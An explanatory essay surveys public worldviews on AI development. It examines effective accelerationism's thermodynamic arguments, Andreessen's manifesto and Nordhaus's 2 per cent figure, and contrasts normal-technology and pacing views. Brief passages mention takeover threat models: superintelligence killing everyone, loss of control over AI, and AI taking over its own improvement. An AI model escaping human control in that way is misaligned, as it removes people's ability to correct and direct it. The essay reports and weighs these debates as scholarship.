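# Public worldviews on AI development: accelerationists, techno-optimists, gradualists, populists and advocates of sovereignty

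## The four questions that divide views on AI

Politicians, company founders, investors, economists and campaigners argue publicly about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly over four questions: how fast AI should advance, what the state should do about it, who should have access to the most capable models, and what should happen to human work. People's answers tend to go together as part of a worldview, meaning a linked set of beliefs about what AI will do, what matters, and who should decide.

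### Basic terms

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules that people wrote by hand. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index designed to compare models across several years, and ranks Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, first among publicly available models on 3 December 2026. Because newer models displace older ones, a law about "frontier models" covers a different set of products each year. Companies may also have stronger models that they have not released, which public rankings cannot include.

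Training produces a list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how a model responds. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from paid access only to open weights in under two weeks. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that on 23 October customers could use the model only through Moonshot's service, and that the company promised to release the weights by 4 November. Before the release, Moonshot could refuse a customer access, but afterwards it could not recall the copies. Raschka found that by early December Kimi was at a level a closed model had reached 93 days before.

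Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits. It is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish it from invention, the development of new methods, and from innovation, the development of products that use those methods. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates the stages with legal work: a new language model is an invention, a research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms widely adopt the tool. Diffusion can take decades or only a few years. Electric dynamos did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only once factory owners had rearranged whole buildings around production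 lines. By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. He uses this to show how far politics lags behind. But software firms that build AI are about the easiest case for diffusion, and it may be slower in hospitals or courts, as it was in factories.

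Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most work humans can do. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it more strictly as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists this definition alongside one from 1997 that refers to industrial and military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. It also lists a five-level Google DeepMind scheme from 2023, whose lowest level requires only the performance of an unskilled person. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the current candidate for AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that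 neither man gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers caution that even a near-perfect result would not prove AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a further difficulty with the economic definition. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its economic value and people move to other work, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" changes as automation proceeds. Two forecasters may give different dates for AGI only because they define it differently.

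Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything. Its abilities must be broad. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. No one has shown the public a superintelligence, so the best current example is a plan for dealing with one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Brockman write that the company should keep building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Narayanan and Kapoor think the concept, as usually understood, is incoherent. They argue that humans have always gained power through tools, and that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

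### Speed, the state, access and work

Answers on speed range from "as fast as possible" to "stop". The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* puts at one end the investors and online activists who see acceleration as a moral imperative because they think delay holds back life-saving progress. It puts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the other end. They believe that any superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone, and they want a global treaty to enforce shutdowns. Amodei, who is in between, wants the most capable models to improve more slowly but calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

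The role of the state is a separate question, because a government can intervene to speed AI up as well as to restrain it. It can subsidise data centres, license developers, ban certain training runs, or leave the field to courts and markets. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton want governments to be ready to license frontier development and order pauses, and to require that AI companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the economist Tyler Cowen also see real risks in AI, according to the Cosmos Institute, but doubt that anyone can predict them well enough to legislate in advance. They would rather let society find out what AI does and respond to particular harms through liability law, standards bodies, disclosure rules and experiments by individual states.

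The question of access is whether to make capable models widely available or restrict them to a few supervised organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor call restriction "nonproliferation", and their examples are export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open weights. They oppose it because it concentrates the market and makes everyone depend on the same few systems. They concede that the choice is hard, because open models help a society defend itself against people who misuse AI but could also release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one proves possible.

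Disputes about work involve both a factual question, whether AI will mostly make workers more productive or mostly replace them, and a question about what people are owed. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and David Autor hold that the outcome depends on choices. For instance, the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, which gives firms a reason to replace staff. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh are more pessimistic, arguing that people might keep finding work and still see their wages fall towards the cost of running the machines. Anyone who accepts that possibility has to decide whether a good income from another source would make up for the fall in wages.

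### Forecasts, values and policies

People who argue about AI in public often mix three kinds of claim. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "AI will transform the economy within ten years". A value is a claim about what matters, such as "growth is more important than stability". A policy is a claim about what somebody should do, such as ban AI, license it, subsidise it or leave it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually open about making more than one kind at once. They present "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it.

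A policy depends on both forecasts and values. Supporters of a ban on open weights predict that criminals would do serious damage with published models and that a ban would keep such models away from them. They also believe that preventing the damage is worth the lost freedom and competition. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism concerns the second prediction. They argue that the know-how is already widespread, the cost of training keeps falling, and malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. A reader could accept this argument, still put safety first, and look for a different policy.

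People who make the same forecast about AI can disagree about what to do. Tamay Besiroglu and Steve Bannon both expect AI to take over much of human work. Besiroglu founded a company, Mechanize, that aims to automate all of it. According to the Cosmos Institute, the company holds that even if wages collapse, the boom in productivity will pay for enough dividends, rents and welfare to keep people out of poverty. Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, sees the loss of jobs as a reason to resist, and he fought a 2025 proposal to penalise American states that regulate AI (Justen, *A guide to the AI tribes*). They disagree partly about facts, since Bannon has little faith that technology companies would share the proceeds. They also disagree about values, because a person who thinks work, family and religious tradition matter in their own right will not accept a dividend as full compensation.

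People can also share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Justen observes that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China". Those who would deny China advanced chips use the phrase, and so do those who would sell them freely. Supporters of sales predict that Chinese firms would come to rely on American technology, while opponents predict that the chips would help China catch up. Because the two sides disagree about what would happen, evidence about what buyers do with the chips could at least narrow the dispute.

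Yudkowsky's history shows the risk of sorting people only by how much change they expect from AI. In 1998 he declared that the foundation of his ethics was to reach the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would remake the world, as fast as possible. By 2023 he was writing that "we need to shut it all down". He expected enormous change both times, but he reversed his policy because he had lost confidence that anyone knew how to make such an intelligence benevolent.

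Attitudes to uncertainty, like values, divide people. Given a small, unmeasurable chance of an irreversible disaster, some people think it obvious that we should wait, while others think it obvious that we should go on and correct mistakes as they come. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis because there is no record of similar past events to count, and that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Those who fear extinction can reply that a democracy that waits for agreement may wait too long. No experiment can settle this disagreement, but experiments and statistics can settle narrower questions, such as how many firms use AI and what happens to the wages of people whose tasks it takes over.

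### The positions

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in late 2022. Its members treat faster technological and economic growth as good in itself. They oppose central control of AI because they suspect that governments would abuse that control and that established companies would use safety rules to shut out rivals.

Techno-optimists believe that technology, usually through markets, is the main source of human welfare. They consider delay harmful because people die of diseases that faster scientific progress would have cured.

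Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes defensive acceleration (d/acc): developing technologies that protect people and spread power faster than those that endanger people and concentrate power. He cares more about the order in which technologies arrive than about the overall pace.

The normal technology view, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and will stay under human control. They want governments to help useful applications spread and to build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks.

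Supporters of pacing want to limit how fast the most advanced AI develops, without stopping AI in general. They hope this will give safety research and public institutions time to catch up.

AI populists oppose AI companies because they see them as a wealthy technological elite that enriches itself at the expense of ordinary people. In the United States, these populists come from both the left and the right.

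Advocates of AI sovereignty want their state to be able to build, run or control the AI it depends on. Some want it to lead other countries in AI, while others mainly want it to avoid relying on another country.

### Two meanings of gradualism

Commentators apply the word "gradualist" to both the normal technology view and pacing, which causes confusion. The normal technology view is a forecast that change will be slow, whereas pacing is a policy of slowing it. People who expect institutions to hold AI back anyway have little reason to support slowing it further. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the benefits will arrive too late or not at all. They favour rules where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine, but warn that clumsy regulation could stop useful applications from spreading.

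Amodei starts from the opposite forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer and argued, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. This programme would lose most of its urgency if he believed that AI's dangers would unfold over several decades.

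The two sides are also describing the speed of different things. Amodei is talking about the capabilities of models, while Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about effects on the economy and society, which they expect to be slow even if progress in methods speeds up without limit. Someone can consistently believe that models are improving very quickly and that the average hospital will need twenty years to reorganise around them. The main disagreement is about where the danger comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks, like benefits, arise mainly when people deploy AI, so slow deployment gives society time to respond. Amodei's list of risks includes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and the loss of control over AI systems, and an attacker with a capable model does not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt it.

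### Ideal types

These positions are what the sociologist Max Weber called ideal types, cases deliberately simplified to make real ones easier to compare. Few people fit any of them exactly. The Cosmos Institute finds that opinions on AI tend to correlate, but adds that a person could in principle hold any combination. Justen, who sorts the debate into "tribes", warns that members of the same tribe differ widely.

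Amodei combines several of these views. Like a techno-optimist, he believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also asks the state to slow frontier AI development, as supporters of pacing do. And he wants the United States to keep its export controls on China so that authoritarian states do not build powerful AI first, an argument that an advocate of national power would make.

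## Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists see technological growth as the latest stage of the physical process that produced life, and believe people should help it along. The movement began in May 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous Twitter users. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them fear that AI could wipe out humanity. The term "accelerationism" comes from an older and much bleaker philosophy.

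### Nick Land

The British philosopher Nick Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. According to Lê's *The no-human future* (2026), he favoured revolt against capitalism in about 1988, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism's technology was better than revolt at undermining people's belief in their own importance. He later moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of the neo-reactionary right, which rejects democracy. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" in 2010.

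Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, explains the idea through feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating off when a room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change instead of correcting it. Land holds that commerce and industry have driven each other in this way throughout the modern era, in a circuit that "grows in order to grow". Mankind, he adds, is "its temporary host, not its master." Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) sums up Land's central idea as that capitalism is already an artificial intelligence, which for now runs on human brains. Its author once told Land that the system ought to serve human purposes, and Land called the author a "monkey socialist" in response.

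Land's theory predicts acceleration more than it advocates it. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê said that people keep asking Land whether he is in favour of acceleration, which is "not really the point", and Land agreed ("Totally"). The founders of e/acc kept his claim that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and credited him in a footnote, but they told people to speed the process up and promised that life would get better. Lê thinks they misunderstood him. White supremacist terrorists also call themselves accelerationists, but they want to provoke racial conflict and social collapse, and have no connection with e/acc.

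### Beff Jezos

The movement's best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. He described its origins in July 2026 on the podcast of another physicist, Steve Hsu. He was working on secret projects at Google, felt watched, and started an anonymous Twitter account under the name Beff Jezos during the isolation of the pandemic. He met like-minded people in the site's live audio rooms, and after one long session they wrote up notes that became the newsletter. In July 2022 he and the pseudonymous co-founder Bayeslord published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Verdon was about to found a chip company, Extropic, and spent his last two weeks of holiday on philosophy.

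It is hard to know how literally to take the early posts. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, Jezos admitted that the launch announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. Verdon told Hsu that he used Jezos as an "instrumental character" and took the position furthest from the prevailing one because Twitter rewarded extremes. But in the same interview he repeated the movement's harshest slogan, "accelerate or die".

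ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the movement an audience. The movement opposed an open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to pause for at least six months. Those who adopted the label included the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator. In an informal Twitter poll, followers split about evenly between left and right. Forbes revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023.

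### The argument from physics

Verdon and Bayeslord begin with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. As they describe it, matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings in ways that help the new arrangement last and copy itself. The relevant energy is free energy, which can still do work. A plant, for example, captures free energy from sunlight, uses it to grow and make seeds, and gives off heat. The heat increases entropy, a measure of how disordered or spread out things are. Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

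Verdon and Bayeslord treat life as an example of this principle. Organisms that copy themselves collectively consume more free energy, so evolution follows from the same principle. Intelligence serves the same function faster, because it lets an animal detect useful patterns in its environment within one lifetime rather than over many generations. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many individuals. Under capitalism these compete, and resources flow to those most useful to civilisation. Verdon and Bayeslord therefore call capitalism a form of intelligence.

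Their case against top-down control follows from this. They argue that a regulator sees only part of what is going on, and that information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy. The regulator's model of society has to be simple enough for people to understand, but society is chaotic. If someone corrupts the people at the top, the whole system fails. They would rather let many competitors experiment and let the market select what works, which they call following the "will of the universe".

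The last part of the argument is the strongest, and it does not depend on physics. Friedrich Hayek made much the same case against central planning in the 1940s, based on the observation that knowledge is scattered among many people. The physics at the start is weaker. Verdon and Bayeslord cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that conflates several separate results. Gavin Crooks proved that the odds of seeing a process run backwards rather than forwards fall exponentially as the entropy it produces increases, which is why eggs break and do not reassemble. It does not follow that a future with more intelligence is more probable than one with less, since a forest fire turns free energy into heat much faster than a forest does.

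Verdon could answer that a fire soon burns out, whereas a good system, in his later account, captures energy in order to persist. This refinement is reasonable, but it means producing entropy is no longer the goal. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* suggests that the scientific language is there mainly to impress technologists, who tend to trust anything that sounds scientific.

### Fisher's theorem

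To show why variety matters, Verdon and Bayeslord cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. They say it states that a population's average fitness changes at a rate "proportional to the variance in fitness". Fitness here means how many copies of itself a variant leaves, and variance measures how widely that number differs between variants.

Suppose that two variants are equally common. One leaves 1 copy of itself per generation and the other leaves 3, so average fitness is 2. After one round of selection, the second variant makes up three-quarters of the population, and the average is

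(¼ × 1) + (¾ × 3) = 2.5.

The gain of 0.5 equals the variance, 1, divided by the old average, 2. If both variants instead leave 2 copies, the average is again 2, but the variance is zero, so selection cannot raise the average. Two populations with the same average can therefore have very different prospects, and a regulator who made every company do the same thing would remove the differences that let better methods win.

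If we run the first example for another round, the fitter variant grows to 90 per cent of the population, but the average rises by only 0.3, to 2.8. Selection uses up the variety that drives it. Unless something keeps producing new variants, one variant takes over and improvement stops. The equivalent in a market is a monopoly. The theorem supports keeping variety, but it gives no reason to think that an unregulated market will keep it. A competition authority that breaks up a dominant firm may do more to maintain variety than one that leaves the firm alone.

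The theorem also implies nothing about welfare. A parasite may leave three copies of itself while a harmless organism leaves one. Verdon complains that a morality based on pleasure leads to slot machines and TikTok, but both succeeded in the kind of competition he recommends.

A rising average also does not protect anyone from a loss they cannot undo. Imagine a variant that, each season, has a 90 per cent chance of leaving 3 copies and a 10 per cent chance of leaving none. Its average is 2.7, higher than that of a variant that always leaves 2. But if a bad season strikes every carrier at once, the first variant has only about a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty seasons, while the steady one survives. People who fear AI catastrophe think humanity is in this position, because there is only one human civilisation.

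Hsu put a version of this to Verdon, saying that Verdon's opponents would accept as much variance as possible if the risk of a disaster for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied "you can't make that trade", arguing that the rare triumphs come from the same unpredictability as the rare disasters. That is sometimes true, but his own examples count against it. He praises start-up accelerators and investors who take "calculated risks". Such investors spread their money over many companies so that no single failure can ruin them, while keeping the chance of a huge gain.

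*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) considers a better reply, that a superintelligence could calculate safety margins for its own growth. It objects that anyone setting such margins has to rely on the past record of a system that nobody can fully observe. Verdon and Bayeslord use nearly the same argument against governments, that nobody can see enough of a complex system to steer it safely. If that is true, nobody can be sure that racing ahead is safe either.

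### From what happens to what should happen

Even if the universe did favour growth in this way, people would need a further reason to support it. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the doctor were right about that, the woman's family would still want the treatment.

Verdon draws a case for expansion from thermodynamics, but the same laws are also compatible with thrift. In 1912 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed a "thermodynamic imperative", which *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes: "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." The book interprets this as forbidding killing and the burning of libraries, since both destroy order that took a long time to build.

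Verdon is also inconsistent about whether people can stop progress. He told Hsu that progress is "inevitable" and that "You don't actually have the power to stop progress". In the same conversation he warned that advocates of AI safety might create a world government, put all advanced AI under its control and leave humanity stagnant until an asteroid wiped it out. This could not happen if progress were inevitable, and the movement would have nothing to prevent. If it can happen, physics does not settle the outcome, and people are entitled to ask why they should choose acceleration. *Make Yourself Human Again* calls such talk of inevitability a "double game", because it demoralises opponents while being presented as only a description of the world.

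In one of the movement's replies, Verdon argues that every gene, idea and culture competes to survive and that those that do not adapt disappear, so anyone who wants their family or values to have a future should accelerate. This prudential argument at least has the right form, because it starts from something people already want, but it works only if acceleration preserves what they value. Verdon admits that it might not, because a lineage that changes very fast loses its connection with what it originally was.

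He also argues that survival is more fundamental than happiness. He thinks pain is a rough signal of danger, so morality should aim directly at persistence, which is what the signal tracks. He would measure a civilisation's progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. But even if pain evolved as a warning, it can still be harmful when there is no danger, as chronic back pain is. He says that when asked why he wanted to maximise suffering, he answered, "What is suffering?", since physics has no objective measure of it. Yet he also argues that his opponents' policies would cause "a lot of suffering and, and oppression", which relies on the ordinary idea of suffering.

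When critics accuse Verdon of caring too little about humans, he compares them to people who shouted at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. But Galileo was correcting a mistake about the Earth's position, which telescope observations could help settle, whereas no observation could show that humans matter less than energy capture.

His most persuasive replies are that AI could help people by solving nuclear fusion, treating disease and lengthening life. Those are good reasons to want faster progress, but any techno-optimist would give them.

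### Intelligence without biology

E/acc differs most sharply from ordinary optimism about technology in accepting that machines may succeed humans. Verdon and Bayeslord write that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They contrast this with transhumanism, whose followers want to improve human beings. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. He thinks intelligence will have to move into machines to spread to the stars, where most free energy is. He also thinks humans would never have evolved if every species had feared its own descendants.

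Machines might be intelligent but feel nothing, in which case a galaxy full of them would contain no one who could enjoy it. The *Notes* dismiss this worry in one sentence, claiming that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will lose out to conscious ones. The *Notes* assume, without offering evidence, that consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough. This is a major assumption for a movement that hopes to spread consciousness through the universe.

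By 2026 Verdon sounded more conciliatory. He told Hsu that he wanted a "symbiotic outcome" in which AI helps people improve their own biology. But he did not promise that humans would survive in their present form. He expected some people to alter their genes, others to merge with machines, and some machines to cut all ties with humanity. He said, "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening".

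*Make Yourself Human Again* says that most of the movement avoids the question of extinction, and gives Land more credit for facing it. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects on moral grounds that e/acc subordinates human dignity to a supposedly inevitable technological imperative. This is a fair charge against the *Notes*, which give human beings no special standing, but less fair to followers who put "e/acc" in their profiles because they liked building things.

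### Policy

Verdon sees no point even in a negotiated pause, because he expects the United States and China would both continue development in secret. The movement's founders do not reject all safety work. Bayeslord called efforts to make AI reliable "valuable work" and objected only to being led by fear. Verdon goes further and argues that dwelling on AI disasters makes them more likely, since people steer towards what they imagine. He has a point about the AI companies, some of whose founders took their ambitions from warnings about superintelligence, but this is poor general advice because imagining disasters, such as fires, also helps people prevent them.

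Verdon once wanted no central control at all, but now accepts that some balance is necessary. His model is the Federal Reserve, which makes one broad decision about interest rates and leaves the rest to companies. For AI, he still thinks that "no regulation is best" until people understand the technology better. He distrusts governments because competition rarely eliminates badly run countries the way it bankrupts badly run companies.

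Verdon argues that if one company or government has far better AI than everyone else, it can predict and manipulate them. He therefore supports open-source AI and wants people to own personal models that nobody else controls. Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) discusses his idea of a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the American constitutional right to bear arms. It would protect people's right to own computing power.

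Concentrated wealth troubles him less. Fortune (2023) reported that he defended billionaires as "proof-of-stake voting", a reference to cryptocurrencies in which people with more coins have more say over the network. According to Mother Jones, Jezos also called charity a waste compared with investing in start-ups, arguing that a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does. But a billionaire who owns a leading AI company has the kind of power that Verdon does not want governments to have. His answer is competition. He is glad that Elon Musk is building AI and wants Musk to have rivals. However, competition can end with one winner, as the Fisher example shows.

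The movement says very little about work. The *Notes* do not discuss jobs or wages. Verdon told Hsu that AI would yield "much more per unit of capital" and so raise everyone's quality of life, but he did not explain how people who own no capital would get their share.

### Dead or absorbed?

By 2026 some observers were calling e/acc dead. The label had largely disappeared from Twitter and technology podcasts, and one explanation was that it no longer set anyone apart because everybody agreed that AI mattered. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, compares accelerationism as a whole to avant-garde art movements such as Futurism, which were short-lived, sometimes intentionally. But he writes that the left-wing versions faded while right-wing accelerationism, in which he includes e/acc, persisted.

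In *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, Metcalf (2025) argues that accelerationist ideas moved into government. He points to executive orders that removed obstacles for AI companies, the replacement of civil servants with AI systems, and the venture capitalists and technology executives around the president. Lê agrees that figures close to e/acc helped Donald Trump win in 2024 with donations and memes. He sees Trump as returning the favour when he announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI.

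The overlap of people is real, but Metcalf's category is very broad. It includes Land, Andreessen and Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants a chief executive to rule the United States as a monarch, and Metcalf concedes that the mixture could be called "irredeemably incoherent". Yarvin's single ruler is the corruptible centre that the *Notes* warn against, and an administration that uses AI to watch immigrants does little to spread power. It is also hard to tell how much e/acc influenced policy, because AI investors had a financial interest in light regulation whether or not they knew e/acc's arguments about thermodynamics.

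The evidence still fits the theory that e/acc was absorbed better than the theory that it died. In August 2025, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) were still discussing the movement's thermodynamic roots in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. That October, partners at Andreessen's investment firm devoted part of *Monitoring the Situation #3* to Land. Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of d/acc, in 2026. He also described Musk's pitch for his rocket company SpaceX as "straight up e/acc gospel". In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) notes that when SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, a major part of the pitch was the claim that the industry was close to AGI or superintelligence. She argues that such beliefs are no longer fringe and that people now treat many of the conclusions as settled fact. This is only partial evidence of e/acc's success,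 because its opponents also believe that AI will transform the world, and many of them held that belief before e/acc's supporters did.

Verdon told Hsu that he had set out to stop excessive regulation of AI and that "we won", at least for now. He called the Trump administration's AI policy good but conceded that the trend might be reversing. He blamed Anthropic for its recent clash with the administration over the company's most powerful models.

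## Techno-optimism and defensive acceleration

Techno-optimists make a simpler case for speed than Verdon does. They argue that technology improves people's lives, so it should arrive sooner. Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known statement of this view in October 2023. His investment firm, a16z, still promotes the essay, and on 1 January 2026 it re-released a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) answer listeners' questions about it. Vitalik Buterin replied to the essay in November 2023, agreeing about the benefits but arguing that the direction of technology matters as much as its speed.

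### The manifesto's argument

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resource use has physical and political limits. By technology he means any new knowledge or tool that lets people make more with less. He cares about growth because he believes that a society without it turns to fighting over what it already has.

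Most economists would accept Andreessen's core claim that lasting growth requires better technology. A farmer gains less from a second tractor than from the first, so a country cannot grow forever by adding more of the same machines. But he overstates his case. He suggests that the world's population may already be shrinking, whereas the United Nations expects it to grow until about the 2080s. He also writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", but honest courts, for example, often cause growth rather than result from it.

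Andreessen would let markets determine which technologies are developed. Like the founders of e/acc, he relies on Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among many people. Entrepreneurs learn from a high price that buyers want more of something, those who supply it make a profit, and competition then brings the price down. Andreessen measures success by falling prices, since a shopper who pays less for bread has in effect had a pay rise. He hopes that cheap intelligence and cheap energy will eventually make all physical goods as cheap as pencils.

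Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Rough arithmetic shows why the argument is serious. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 6 million more.

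The same arithmetic can justify delay. About 8 billion people are alive today, so if an extra year of preparation lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average. Nobody knows how much a year would actually lower the risk, but Andreessen leaves this out, which amounts to assuming zero. He lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a "demoralization campaign" against technology. The word "murder" is also too broad, because it would apply equally to an investor who backs a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine.

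Andreessen opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone whether or not they work. He says it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He accepts some welfare, and sees no conflict between profits and a system that protects the vulnerable. He objects to a basic income because he thinks people need to be useful and to take pride in what they do. His objection relies on his forecast that there will always be jobs because human wants are endless. If machines did take over most paid work, people would lose that source of pride even with a basic income, and without one they would also be poor.

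### Machines that serve people

Andreessen is close to e/acc. His list of "patron saints" begins with the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, and he borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land. But unlike Land, who sees humanity as capitalism's temporary host, Andreessen insists, "All the machines work for us."

Andreessen also differs from the founders of e/acc in wanting many more humans, 50 billion or more on Earth and others on new planets. He values energy because it gives people light, safety and warmth, not because using it increases entropy. This gives him a better answer than Verdon has to why anyone should want acceleration.

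However, he never explains why machines would go on serving people. He writes that we "will always be the masters of technology", but the tools of the past could not make plans of their own. He concedes that machines already make decisions for us, but argues that material abundance gives us more than enough freedom in return. Yet people can be well provided for and still have little control over their lives.

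Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says he is no utopian. Meyer (2023) disputed both claims the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is clearly right about the politics, since Andreessen's list of enemies includes socialism, central planning and "tech ethics". The charge of utopianism is more debatable. Andreessen says change happens only at the margin, but he also wants to raise everyone to rich countries' level of energy use and then increase that level a thousandfold.

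### The 2 per cent figure

Andreessen argues that the public gains most from new technology. He says the economist William Nordhaus has shown that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the economic value they create, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic".

The figure comes from Nordhaus's 2004 study *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, which covers American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. A Schumpeterian profit, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is what a company earns from an innovation on top of the normal return on its capital. Nordhaus used statistics on productivity, costs and profits to estimate that these profits came to about 2.2 per cent of the total gain from innovation. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of the gain from an innovation and that their share then shrank by about a fifth each year, which would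 take it below 1 per cent within ten years.

Rivals copied the companies and forced their prices down, so "philanthropic" is the wrong word for money the companies did not choose to give away. A company that rivals cannot copy may keep far more. Nordhaus's data also end before the smartphone, and before a few internet companies came to dominate their markets.

An average is also a poor guide to who gains. If ten inventions are equally valuable, and nine inventors each keep 1 per cent of the value while the tenth keeps 11 per cent, the average is still 2 per cent. The average also doesn't show who gets the other 98 per cent. Suppose a machine saves customers $110 million, earns its inventor $2 million and costs the workers it replaces $12 million in wages. The inventor has kept 2 per cent of a net gain of $100 million, but the workers are worse off.

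Nordhaus's result supports the claim that past innovation mostly benefited people other than the innovators. But even a small share of a very large sum can bring power. If AI added $10 trillion a year to the world's income, a 2 per cent share would be $200 billion a year, perhaps going to a handful of companies.

### Optimism with an active state

Andreessen ties technology closely to free markets, but his own examples suggest that the two are separable. He credits technology with the Green Revolution, which raised harvests in poor countries, and with the internet. Governments and charitable foundations paid for much of the plant breeding behind the Green Revolution, and the internet grew out of a network funded by the US Defense Department. He also praises President Nixon's call for 1,000 nuclear power plants, which was a government plan.

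The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue for an active state in their book *Abundance* (2025). They say the United States is short of homes, clean energy and public transport largely because of its own rules. Since the 1970s, American liberals have passed laws to stop governments and companies doing harm, and opponents can now use those laws to delay almost any project. California's voters approved money for a high-speed railway between Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2008, and it is still not carrying passengers. Andreessen also objects to this power to block projects, and lists "vetocracy" among his enemies.

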